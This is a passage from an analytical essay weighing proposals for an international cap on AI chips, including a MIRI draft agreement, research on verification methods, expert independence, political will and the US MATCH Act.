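This reply is more convincing to people who expect superintelligence soon, since they may well see shared control by governments as the less dangerous choice. People who doubt it will see governments gaining new powers over an important technology to guard against an unlikely threat. The reply also offers little to countries outside the council, which could not veto its decisions.

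The draft leaves countries outside the agreement one form of access, renting monitored chips in member states, although members could ban this if necessary, according to the paper. Guaranteeing outsiders a share of that capacity would protect them better, but it would leave less for the countries whose companies had accepted the cap.

### What drafts and experts can settle

Unlike a general call for a cap, the MIRI draft specifies who would set the limit and what would happen if its two leading members disagreed. It leaves other details to unwritten annexes, including what counts as an AI chip, which factories are covered and how inspectors would monitor them. A cap could easily fail because of these details, as chips that don't use HBM show.

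Scher and Thiergart estimated, from earlier publications and discussions with specialists, that most of the verification methods they studied need years of development. They also found that if AI chips were in fewer countries, fewer governments' participation would be crucial. Their estimates help identify which parts need more research, but they assumed strong political support for an agreement, so the estimates can't be used to judge whether governments would provide it.

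The experts may all be right that having only a few suppliers makes control feasible, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of them work together, so their papers are not independent tests of the idea. Scher co-wrote two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and Koopmanschap co-wrote a third. Barnett helped write the MIRI draft and then based his own analysis on it.

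The least certain question is whether governments would accept the burdens of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They expect leaders to act if they come to understand the risks, but improving the draft agreement cannot test that prediction.

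Governments could test parts of the system without agreeing to a cap. The MIRI proposal starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include a trial inspection at one packaging plant or a shared record of its output. The MATCH Act could provide a test without that cooperation. If Congress passes it and the Netherlands refuses to follow, ASML will have to decide whether to obey a US order to stop sales that the Dutch government still allows.
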